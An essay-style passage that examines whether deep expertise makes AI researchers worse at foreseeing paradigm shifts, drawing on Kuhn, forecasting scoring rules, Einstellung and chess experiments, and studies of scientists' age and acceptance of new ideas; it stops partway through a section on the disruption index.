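# Does deep expertise make AI researchers worse at anticipating paradigm shifts?

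## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have replaced their main methods several times since the 1950s. People who have to fund the next replacement, regulate it or make it safe would like some warning, and would naturally ask the researchers. A common claim is that those who know a field deeply are the last to see it change, which would make AI researchers the wrong people to ask.

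The journalist David Epstein argued the general version of this claim in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, a 2019 essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that expert forecasters in science, economics and politics have a dismal record, and that good foresight takes a style of thinking that is rare among experts "certain that their deep knowledge has granted them a special grasp" of the future. The blogger Allen Hoskins applied the argument to AI in 2023, in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*. Hoskins wrote that most heads of academic AI laboratories grew up when neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting the connections between many simple units) barely worked. He argued that they expect progress to continue at that slow pace, and so "might actually be the last ones to notice" an explosion in AI.

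That sounds like one proposition, but it contains at least four:

1. Knowledge of a field can block better ideas within it.
2. Established researchers resist new paradigms.
3. Generalists forecast abrupt change better than experts do.
4. Depth of expertise, meaning how long and how narrowly a person has worked in a field, causes the difference.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Psychologists study the blocking of ideas as the Einstellung effect, in which people miss a better solution because, as *Inflexibility of Experts* describes it, they pick a familiar one instead. A chess master who does this during a game may still judge very well how likely it is that somebody will find a new opening next year. Researchers can resist a method out of self-interest while privately expecting it to succeed. Generalists might forecast better than experts only because they have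 practised forecasting, and not because they lack deep expertise. Deep expertise might also reduce a researcher's foresight in some ways but still leave that researcher ahead of every generalist, if the knowledge helps more than it hurts.

Even the link between deep expertise and rigid thinking is weaker than the claim requires. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management scholar Erik Dane coined the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a high level of stability in a person's mental models of a field. He argued that entrenchment varies with the person's working environment and focus of attention as well as with expertise.

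### Paradigm shifts and discontinuities

Testing the claim requires a more precise definition of "paradigm shift" than ordinary use provides. Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described how a mature science alternates between two phases. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm and use it to solve puzzles that they expect to be solvable. They set aside most results that don't fit, often rightly. For example, for sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest Earth) was half the observed value. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. When stubborn anomalies accumulate and researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, the field enters a crisis. The crisis may end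 in a revolution, which Kuhn called a "reconstruction of the field from new fundamentals".

Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes the disciplinary matrix, which is everything a research community shares (including theories, values, instruments and metaphysics), from the exemplar, a single admired solution that researchers use as a model for their own. A paradigm shift can be defined to cover both senses, as a change in the methods, assumptions and model problems that a research field takes for granted. This definition does not depend on how fast the change happens. Revolutions differ in kind from normal science, and a field can lose something in one, such as an explanation it used to have.

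Applying Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift to AI stretches it. His book is about the natural sciences, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called AI a "science of the artificial". *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses Simon's phrase but still applies Kuhn's idea, and attributes one shift to the practical difficulty of getting human knowledge into programs. In a field with a goal to reach, researchers can abandon a method simply because another works better, with no anomaly in nature to explain.

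Kuhn also noted that a revolution need only seem like one to the people whose paradigm it upsets. Astronomers could accept X-rays as one more addition to knowledge, but X-rays conflicted with the paradigm of Kelvin and others who worked on radiation theory. So whether "the experts" foresaw a change in AI depends on which experts we mean. A specialist in hand-written grammar rules and a specialist in neural networks would have experienced the same change quite differently.

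A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity well beyond what its earlier trend implied, and it can occur without a paradigm shift. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps in years ahead of the trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower was a discontinuity of roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure, but it involved no paradigm shift in any science. The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead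 if it had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

Three episodes in recent AI serve as test cases. The first is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which took over machine learning after a network named AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual test of image labelling. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, treat 2013 as the first year of a paradigm shift. Of the three cases, this one fits Kuhn's definition best, because the leading conferences turned from older statistical methods to the new ones and expertise in the old methods lost much of its value. It fits the other definition badly. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of images, when no team in the previous two years had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this jump at three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on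 its logarithm and six on its reciprocal, all short of the ten-year threshold. But the contest was only two years old, so the earlier trend is based on very little data and the calculation is weak evidence either way.

Large language models, which learn from text by predicting what comes next, are a more arguable paradigm shift. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* counts them as one because developers stopped building a separate system for each application and began building systems whose abilities carry over from task to task. Practitioners were less sure what counts as a paradigm shift. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, between November 2022 and May 2023. Many of them used "paradigm shift" for changes of method that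 happen every few years. They disagreed over whether making models bigger was exploration or just routine exploitation of a known method, and a minority argued that the latest models showed surprising new behaviour. The change came through a series of models over several years, and it is hard to point to a discontinuity, where one result on one fixed test broke the trend.

Reasoning models are nearly the reverse of the AlexNet case. They are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers added this stage of training to the existing foundations, so a strict reader of Kuhn would call the models normal science. But the measured change is clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast, on three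 of four measures. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and developers began giving models more computing power per answer at about the same time.

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, compared with 130.0 for the best model released by the end of that summer. That is 13 months of progress in under three months, so the discontinuity was less than a year. Meeting the ten-year threshold would have required about 60 points, but the index rose 36 points in total from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A threshold that suits ships and bridges can therefore miss every change in a field moving this fast.

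### Producing, accepting and predicting

A researcher can produce a new paradigm, accept one that others have produced, or predict one before it exists. Most evidence concerns only one of these, but writers often cite it as if it settled all three.

Kuhn's best-known remark on the subject is about who produces new paradigms, not who anticipates them. He wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field", because they have little commitment to the old rules. In a footnote, he concedes that this is close to a cliché and "badly needs systematic investigation". He also writes in the same passage that the new idea comes to someone deeply immersed in the crisis, which does not describe an outsider who doesn't know the subject. Even if every inventor were a newcomer, most newcomers would invent nothing, and they might have no idea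 what anyone else was about to invent.

Bao and colleagues provide evidence about accepting a paradigm shift rather than anticipating one. They followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning scientists and measured how far each person's new work overlapped with their old work, before and after AlexNet. Overlap is a measure of behavior, and people can have reasons besides disbelief for continuing their old work. Funders and employers reward steady output, as Bao and colleagues note, and retraining takes time. A professor could have been certain in 2013 that deep learning would win and still have finished a grant on older methods. In their historical background, Bao and colleagues also write that the mainstream of the field largely failed to anticipate the shift because it considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant, but their career data do not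 test this claim.

A researcher can predict that a field will change, when it will change, or what it will change into. Kuhn thought the last was usually impossible to predict, since even the inventor of a new paradigm seldom sees its shape in advance. The online essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* suggests that today's language models became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, between OpenAI's GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. On that view, failing to foresee them was a notable error for a forecaster in 2021 but not for one in 2015.

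Predicting when a paradigm shift will come can be easier than predicting what it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, estimates timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *n* years has an even chance of lasting *n* more. In its usual form, the rule puts the chance of a change within *t* years at *t*/(*t* + *n*). The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years was 3/12, or 25%. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gave a 25% chance within about five years. The calculation requires no understanding of transformers, but it does require deciding which past advances were equally large, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 counts as an advance of the same size, the wait for an even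 chance of another falls from nine years to two.

### Scoring a forecast

Predictions are useful because they can be scored. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

A scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

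Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten possible breakthroughs a 5% chance, and a bolder one gives each 20%. Two of the ten happen. The cautious forecaster's Brier score is (2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.1825, and the bolder one's is (2 × 0.80² + 8 × 0.20²)/10 = 0.16. Under the logarithmic rule, their penalties are 0.640 and 0.500, respectively. The bolder forecaster scores better under both rules, with a wider relative margin under the logarithmic one.

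| Breakthroughs that happen, out of ten | Brier, 5% forecaster | Brier, 20% forecaster | Logarithmic, 5% forecaster | Logarithmic, 20% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.051 | 0.223 |
| One | 0.0925 | 0.1000 | 0.346 | 0.362 |
| Two | 0.1825 | 0.1600 | 0.640 | 0.500 |

If there had been one fewer breakthrough, the ranking would have flipped, again under both rules. Ten questions are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and tests of AI forecasts often cover few independent events.

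The Brier and logarithmic rules treat near-certain forecasts differently. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 5% to 1% would have raised the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty from 3.0 to 4.6. A forecast of 0% would have received an infinite logarithmic penalty. Which rule is right for breakthroughs depends on how much worse it is to rule one out than to think it unlikely.

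Calibration also doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell which breakthroughs are coming. The bolder forecaster was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which two would happen. Someone who gave those two 60% and the other eight 10% would be less well calibrated on these ten events, but would have a Brier score of 0.04, a quarter of the bolder forecaster's (lower is better). If deep knowledge of a field helps with forecasting at all, it should help with picking out the right two.

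### Compared with whom, and how deep

An expert's forecasting score means little unless it is compared with other people's, because experts can do badly on hard questions and still beat everyone else. The claim usually comes with a list of embarrassing expert predictions, which proves very little because it leaves out what other people were predicting at the time. Where researchers have made the comparison, the answer can vary by topic. In *Long range subjective probability* (2016), specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not changes to national borders.

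Experts can also be wrong by expecting too much of a new approach, rather than by being slow to accept it. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes how deep learning researchers, after decades of being told what neural networks could never do and then doing it, came to dismiss even well-founded doubts, such as those about whether anyone can predict crime or job performance.

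The choice of comparison group matters as much as having one. A generalist forecaster makes predictions across many subjects without specialist training in most of them. A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster chosen for an unusually accurate record in past tournaments. The label grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a team run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to Epstein's Atlantic essay, it was one of five teams in a four-year contest that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, launched in 2011, with questions such as whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date. Because superforecasters are selected for accuracy and ordinary AI researchers are not, that selection may be the reason if superforecasters predict better. A fairer comparison would use AI researchers who were also chosen for their forecasting records.

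"Expert" also needs a definition. It can mean the author of a single conference paper or someone who has spent thirty years on one technique, and a claim about depth requires a measure that distinguishes them, such as years in the field or the share of a person's work devoted to one method, taken before the event in question. Age, status and financial stake all tend to rise with depth, and any of them could make forecasts worse. Hoskins's own post offers two other possible explanations, that academics' careers depend on approaches that bigger models could make irrelevant, and that most academics lack access to the most powerful systems. *Intuitions by ML researchers may get progressively worse* extends the point about access, arguing that the systems researchers have hands-on experience with will differ more and more from the ones that matter most. If lack of access is the problem, a deeply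 specialised researcher inside a leading laboratory should forecast well, and knowing less would not improve anyone's forecasts. A test to separate these explanations would ask researchers with equal access but different depth the same questions on the same date, and check whether accuracy falls as depth rises.

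## How existing knowledge can block a better solution

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how knowledge blocks better ideas, mostly with an experiment Abraham Luchins designed. Luchins gave people arithmetic puzzles about three jugs of known size and an unlimited supply of water, and asked them to measure out a given amount. Suppose jug A holds 21 units, jug B 127 and jug C 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins's participants first solved five puzzles in a row with this formula, B − A − 2C.

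Participants then got puzzles with two solutions. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the formula still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3 units. More than 80% of participants missed the shorter method, according to the summary in *Inflexibility of Experts*. The next puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the formula gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. In this original demonstration of the Einstellung effect, 64% of the people who had practised the formula failed that puzzle, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice puzzles.

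Using the long method on a puzzle that either method solves may not be a mistake. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised solver can finish the long method in seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably take more time than it saved. That reasoning doesn't apply to the puzzle that only the short method solves, but people don't always fail it as often as Luchins's participants did. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between zero and 40 practice puzzles. Of the students who did five, only 27% used the short method on both of the next two puzzles, but every student in that group solved the puzzle that required it. Of those who did 40, only 43% solved it.

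Repetition made people more rigid. One theory predicted that flexibility would return with longer practice, but Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this. However, using one formula on 40 puzzles takes well under an hour and doesn't make anyone an expert.

### Chess players

The psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet looked for the effect in experts. They chose chess players because chess has an official rating system. The average rating is 1500 points, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 200. Candidate masters are about three standard deviations above average, masters four, international masters five and grandmasters five and a half.

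In the first of the three experiments in *Inflexibility of Experts*, 34 chess players of four ranks looked for the quickest win in a position that had two. One was smothered mate, a five-move win with a queen sacrifice that all young players learn. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. A second position was the same except that one black bishop was on a different square, which ruled out smothered mate and left only the three-move win.

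All six grandmasters found the three-move win in the position that also offered the familiar solution. Half of the international masters found it, as did two of the eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters. Everyone who missed the win there found it in the matched position, so they had the knowledge they needed, but the familiar solution had stopped them from using it.

To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave the matched position to weaker players, who never had the familiar solution to distract them. A second experiment asked 36 new experts for the best move in each of four positions that were more likely to come up in a real game. The table pairs each group of experts with the players about three standard deviations below them.

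| Experts who had both solutions available | Found the better one | Weaker players who had only the better one | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Grandmasters and international masters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
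| Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

The groups were small (the 13% is one player out of eight), but both experiments showed the same pattern. When a familiar solution was on the board, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when there wasn't one. Those weaker players would almost never beat the experts in ordinary play.

The experts who failed did try to find a better solution. They thought aloud as they worked, and in the first experiment all of them noticed smothered mate first and then kept looking for something shorter. Those who failed searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. A later eye-tracking study, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, helps explain why their search failed. Players who believed they were looking for alternatives kept looking at the parts of the board that fitted their first idea.

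Stronger players were much less likely to miss the better move. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters missed it 8% of the time, masters 31% and candidate masters 65%. The strongest players were more likely to see it immediately and, when they didn't, more likely to find it afterwards. They found it afterwards in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the way to avoid inflexibility "is not less expertise but more".

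The table suggests that expertise may not weaken the effect. By the researchers' own measure, the top group in the second experiment lost as much as everyone else, since its 92% is about the same as the 91% of players three standard deviations below, although comparisons this close to 100% are imprecise. The best players may simply have enough skill to lose three standard deviations and still find the move. In that case, whether someone finds the better solution depends on how hard the problem is for them. The researchers saw this on a fifth, easier position, where every candidate master found the better move but fewer than half of the average players did. The open problems of a research field are hard for everyone in it, so existing knowledge may block even its best people.

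The third experiment most closely resembles research. Its 12 participants all specialised in one line of play. In the first position, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the specialists knew it would. In the third, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters chose the plan, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the participants considered it but dismissed it. Researchers face a similar problem when a method they rejected for good reasons becomes workable because something else has changed.

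These results count against the premise that more depth means more rigidity, but they don't test it directly. A chess rating measures how well someone plays, not how long or how narrowly they have worked. Someone can play at a club for forty years and still have a modest rating. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that long experience often comes without great skill. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) summarises his argument that most people's skills become automatic, after which they stop improving and find the skills hard to change. The best performers avoid this by continuing to seek feedback and refine what they do. If so, long experience without feedback could produce rigidity that a chess study sorting players by rating would not detect. The third experiment also can't show whether narrowness did any harm, because it had no players from outside the specialty.

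### Experts on unfamiliar ground

Writers who think experts are rigid usually cite a different set of studies. In one, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the deep structure of the game, such as a new bidding procedure, hurt experts' play more than novices'. But the experts lost only part of their lead. As Bilalić and colleagues note, they still played the altered game better than the novices did.

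Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, tested whether knowing about baseball gets in the way of solving word puzzles. Participants saw three words, one after another, and had to find a fourth that makes a familiar phrase with each. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home", which a baseball fan thinks of at once because of home plate. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but "home" fits the first two words, so a fan may have settled on it by the time the third appears. On misleading puzzles like this one, participants who knew a lot about baseball solved 15% and those who knew little solved 40%. Both groups solved 50% of the puzzles unrelated to baseball. The difference on misleading puzzles is large, but the experiment had only 24 participants, all undergraduates, and anyone who answered at least 15 of 45 baseball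 questions correctly counted as highly knowledgeable.

The best-known of these studies has not held up. Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, showed people in Munich a drawing of a tilted glass and asked them to draw the surface of the water. The surface stays level however far the glass tilts, but many people draw it at a slant. Waitresses and bartenders made larger errors than other groups, such as bus drivers and students. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that serving drinks teaches people to judge the liquid against the rim of the glass rather than against the ground. To their knowledge, this was the only documented case of performance declining with experience.

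Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1997) repeated the experiment in North America with groups better matched for age, sex and education, and got the opposite result. Both studies had only about 20 people in each subgroup. *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task* (Tenney, Rochford and colleagues, 2026) registered its methods in advance and tested 407 people in Germany, many of them during Munich's Oktoberfest. The average error was 9.2 degrees for people who served drinks and 9.5 for people who didn't, which was not a statistically significant difference. Tenney and colleagues also noted that many writers who cite the 1995 result as evidence that experience can do harm don't mention the contrary result from 1997.

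Bilalić and colleagues object more generally that all three studies tested people outside their expertise. A waitress is an expert at carrying drinks, not at drawing water levels. A baseball fan has no special skill at word puzzles, and nobody is yet an expert at bridge with new rules. So these studies show that knowledge can mislead people in a neighbouring field, whereas the common claim is that it misleads them in their own.

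The objection is fair for the word puzzle and the tilted glass, but weaker for bridge. Like altered bridge, a paradigm shift changes the rules, so experts under the old rules may not be experts under the new ones. That makes altered bridge a better model of how established researchers will adapt than ordinary chess, where the rules never change. But it can't show whether the players would have predicted the new rules.

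Garry Marchant and colleagues had experienced tax practitioners and students read about a tax rule that disqualified some standard business deductions, and then apply it. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports that the practitioners were less likely than the students to apply the new rule correctly, even though learning new tax rules is part of their job. But the practitioners had been told of the change, so the study is evidence about how experts adjust to a new rule, not about whether they expect one.

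### Cognitive entrenchment

Dane's theory of cognitive entrenchment is a general account of how expertise could make people rigid. As Trinh describes it, people learning a field build mental models of it that become larger, more detailed, more interconnected and more accurate. Constant use also makes these models more stable. Eventually the expert settles on a best way to solve a problem and is unlikely to change it.

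In Dane's theory, experts can keep their knowledge without becoming rigid if their working environment keeps changing, which forces them to revise their mental models, or if they also attend to things outside their field. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a single technique in a quiet specialty could therefore be much more entrenched than one with an equally long career who has had to learn new methods every few years. Many researchers in natural language processing told interviewers that methods in their field change that often, so the theory would predict less entrenchment among them than among experts in a field that changes little.

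This prediction is plausible, but Trinh found little evidence for it in a 2019 review. No study had tested either of Dane's two conditions, and none had measured cognitive entrenchment in an organisation. Some of the evidence behind the theory has also weakened since Dane, like other writers, cited the 1995 water-level result without the contrary one. The experiment with 40 jug puzzles supports the idea that repetition stabilises a habit. The chess results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, since grandmasters presumably have the most developed mental models.

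Trinh argued that experts' motives matter as well as their mental models. Experts have reputations to protect, so they may avoid trying things they could fail at. In a small sample of healthcare professionals, this concern with proving one's ability partly explained why experts were less flexible. Among those who rated themselves as very humble, other people rated those with greater expertise as more flexible.

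Older experiments with water jugs also suggest that threats to self-esteem matter. Shulman describes one by Robert Harris, in which the experimenter was abusive to participants or told them that they had "strong, unconscious, neurotic tendencies". These participants were no quicker than others to fall into the habit of using the long method, but they found the habit harder to break. If pressure causes much of the rigidity that people see in experts, then that rigidity comes from having a reputation to protect, and a deeply knowledgeable researcher without one might be less rigid.

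### Feeling like an expert

Some psychologists have studied the effect of feeling like an expert separately from the effect of being one. In 2015, Victor Ottati and colleagues proposed that people think experts have earned the right to be dogmatic, and so become more closed-minded when they feel like experts themselves. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. In one experiment, people who had just succeeded on easy questions about politics said they were less open to other political views than people who had struggled with hard ones. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018 and found the effect with only some of the methods used to make people feel like experts.

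A related problem is overclaiming, which means saying you know things you don't. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to say they knew made-up financial terms. An easy geography quiz, which made people feel more knowledgeable, also led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. But in a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers found that people who actually knew more about a subject overclaimed less.

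An easy quiz changes how expert people feel without changing what they know, so these experiments can't show that deep expertise closes minds. The 2024 result suggests that real knowledge gives some protection against this, but it doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Wiley describes an experiment in which physics and music experts read texts about their own subjects. The experts understood the texts better than non-experts did but overestimated their own understanding, which the non-experts judged more accurately. A forecaster with the same weakness could know more than anyone else about which breakthroughs are likely and still state probabilities that are too extreme.

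### From puzzles to forecasts

The task in these experiments is quite different from forecasting. Participants had seconds or minutes to find an existing solution, while a researcher forecasting a field's future has years to watch it develop and doesn't have to find the new method personally.

The extra time should help, because other people can point out what an expert has missed. A candidate master who can't find the three-move win will recognise it as soon as a grandmaster shows it to them. So a field needs only a few people to get past the familiar idea, if the others listen. But time helps only if people spend it considering other approaches. The chess players gave up after about ten seconds because they already had a winning move and didn't know there was a better one. A research method that keeps producing good results could discourage a wider search in the same way, and for much longer.

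It should help even more that researchers can estimate the chance of a new method without knowing what it would be, as with the Lindy calculation. The Einstellung effect would distort that estimate only if they judged an alternative unlikely because they couldn't think of one. People may well reason this way, but the jug and chess experiments didn't test this.

In one part of the chess study, Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked them to predict what share of each group would find the better one. For the first experiment, the players predicted 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters. The true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One of the 12 said that no master would miss the shorter win. These experts overestimated how many players would find the better solution, the opposite of what the common claim would suggest. But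 they had already seen the answer, unlike a researcher forecasting an unknown method. Their mistake is more like that of someone who has found a better method and expects everyone else to see its merits quickly.

A study of Australian firefighters comes closer to prediction in a real field. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experts how a bushfire would spread, and the experts made opposite predictions depending on the problem's context. They seem to have used different knowledge depending on the situation the question brought to mind. Only one, a senior expert, could solve a problem with conflicting cues. Bilalić and colleagues compare this person to their grandmasters and attribute the success of both to a large, well-organised memory of past cases.

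For that reason, AI researchers can take only limited comfort from the grandmasters. A grandmaster has studied many thousands of positions and found out quickly which moves worked, whereas a researcher lives through only a few paradigm shifts in a career and may wait a decade to learn whether a forecast was right. Expertise in today's methods may give a researcher many ways to solve today's problems but very little practice at predicting when those methods will be replaced.

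## Whether established scientists resist new paradigms

Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that new scientific truths don't win by persuading the people who oppose them. They win because those people "eventually die" and younger scientists, who learned the new ideas from the start, replace them. The economist Paul Samuelson shortened this to science progressing one funeral at a time, and sociologists call it Planck's principle.

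Kuhn remarked that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always very young or new to their field. This is a separate hypothesis, about who produces a paradigm rather than who accepts one. It also combines two traits that don't always occur together. A fifty-year-old chemist who moves into biology is new to the field but not young.

### Age and the acceptance of a theory

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle by examining British scientists' written opinions of Darwin's theory of evolution from 1859, when he published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. The sample was 78 scientists, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities.

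Most of the scientists had accepted evolution by 1869, and how quickly they accepted it was unrelated to their age in 1859. The small minority who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. The theory won mainly by changing minds within a decade, which Planck thought rarely happened.

Later tests gave Planck little more support. Diamond found that age was only a weak factor in whether economic historians accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. One possible reason is that backing a theory most colleagues reject is riskier for someone without a permanent post, so younger geologists may have kept quiet even if they found the theory convincing.

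### When an eminent scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggested that these results are weak because scientists have too much to lose by ignoring a paradigm shift once it has clearly arrived. Eminent scientists may have more power to hold back ordinary advances, whose merits are easier to dispute.

The three economists tested this in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used keywords and the text of papers to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been working, and compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientist had not died.

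After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the fall within five years. The number of these papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% of the literature rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its existing questions, but with newer ideas from elsewhere.

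These results fit Kuhn's point about newcomers better than his point about youth, since the entrants were new to the subfield but not necessarily new to science. They also provide little evidence about old age, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the change after older stars died was small and uncertain. If old age made scientists resist new ideas, the deaths of the oldest stars should have had the largest effect, unless those stars had already lost much of their influence.

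Azoulay and colleagues had no record of what the stars thought of the newcomers' ideas, so they couldn't test whether the stars had failed to see the value of those ideas. They did check whether the stars directly controlled funding or publication. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and another three edited journals. That is far too few for such control to explain the results.

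Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leader. Their output rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4% after the death of a less-cited one, a rise that could be chance. The stars' collaborators may also have kept people out. After the deaths of more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on funding panels, but didn't rise where more of them had. These are correlations, and some of the differences are statistically uncertain, but they suggest that an idea may have to wait until a leading scientist dies, even if that scientist would have liked it.

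The study also provides little evidence about paradigm shifts, because Azoulay and colleagues deliberately chose a science working within a settled paradigm. The newcomers changed the direction of their subfields without overturning what people in them already believed.

### How experts score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, observed experts' judgements directly by running the first round of a real grant competition at a US medical school, on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored about 15 proposals, picked at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals.

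The team used the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers to measure how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own research. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Evaluators whose specialty was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose specialty was most distant. Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, although a little novelty raised scores.

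Boudreau and colleagues found no significant sign that the experts closest to a proposal penalised novelty more than experts from other parts of medicine did. The results above therefore may not mean that deep knowledge makes people hostile to new ideas.

This also counts against self-interest as an explanation, since evaluators who wanted to hold back rivals would be harshest on novel proposals close to their own work. The researchers concluded that specialists notice more flaws, and that evaluators in general misread ideas that depart from established work. The closest experts also seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart.

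However, nobody knows which proposals deserved high scores. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the most novel ones were worse on average, in which case the experts were right to mark them down. Since every evaluator was a successful medical researcher, the experiment also can't show whether people with no medical training would have judged novel proposals better.

### Age, field-switching and disruptive research

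More recent studies have looked for resistance in citation records. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes one covering 12.5 million scientists, published in *Science* in May 2026. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans found that as scientists' careers go on, they become more likely to connect previously unrelated work and less likely to publish papers that displace older ones. Evans said that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

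The study measured displacement with the disruption index. For any paper, let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both it and its references, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The index is (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*), which runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later authors cite the paper but not the work it built on.

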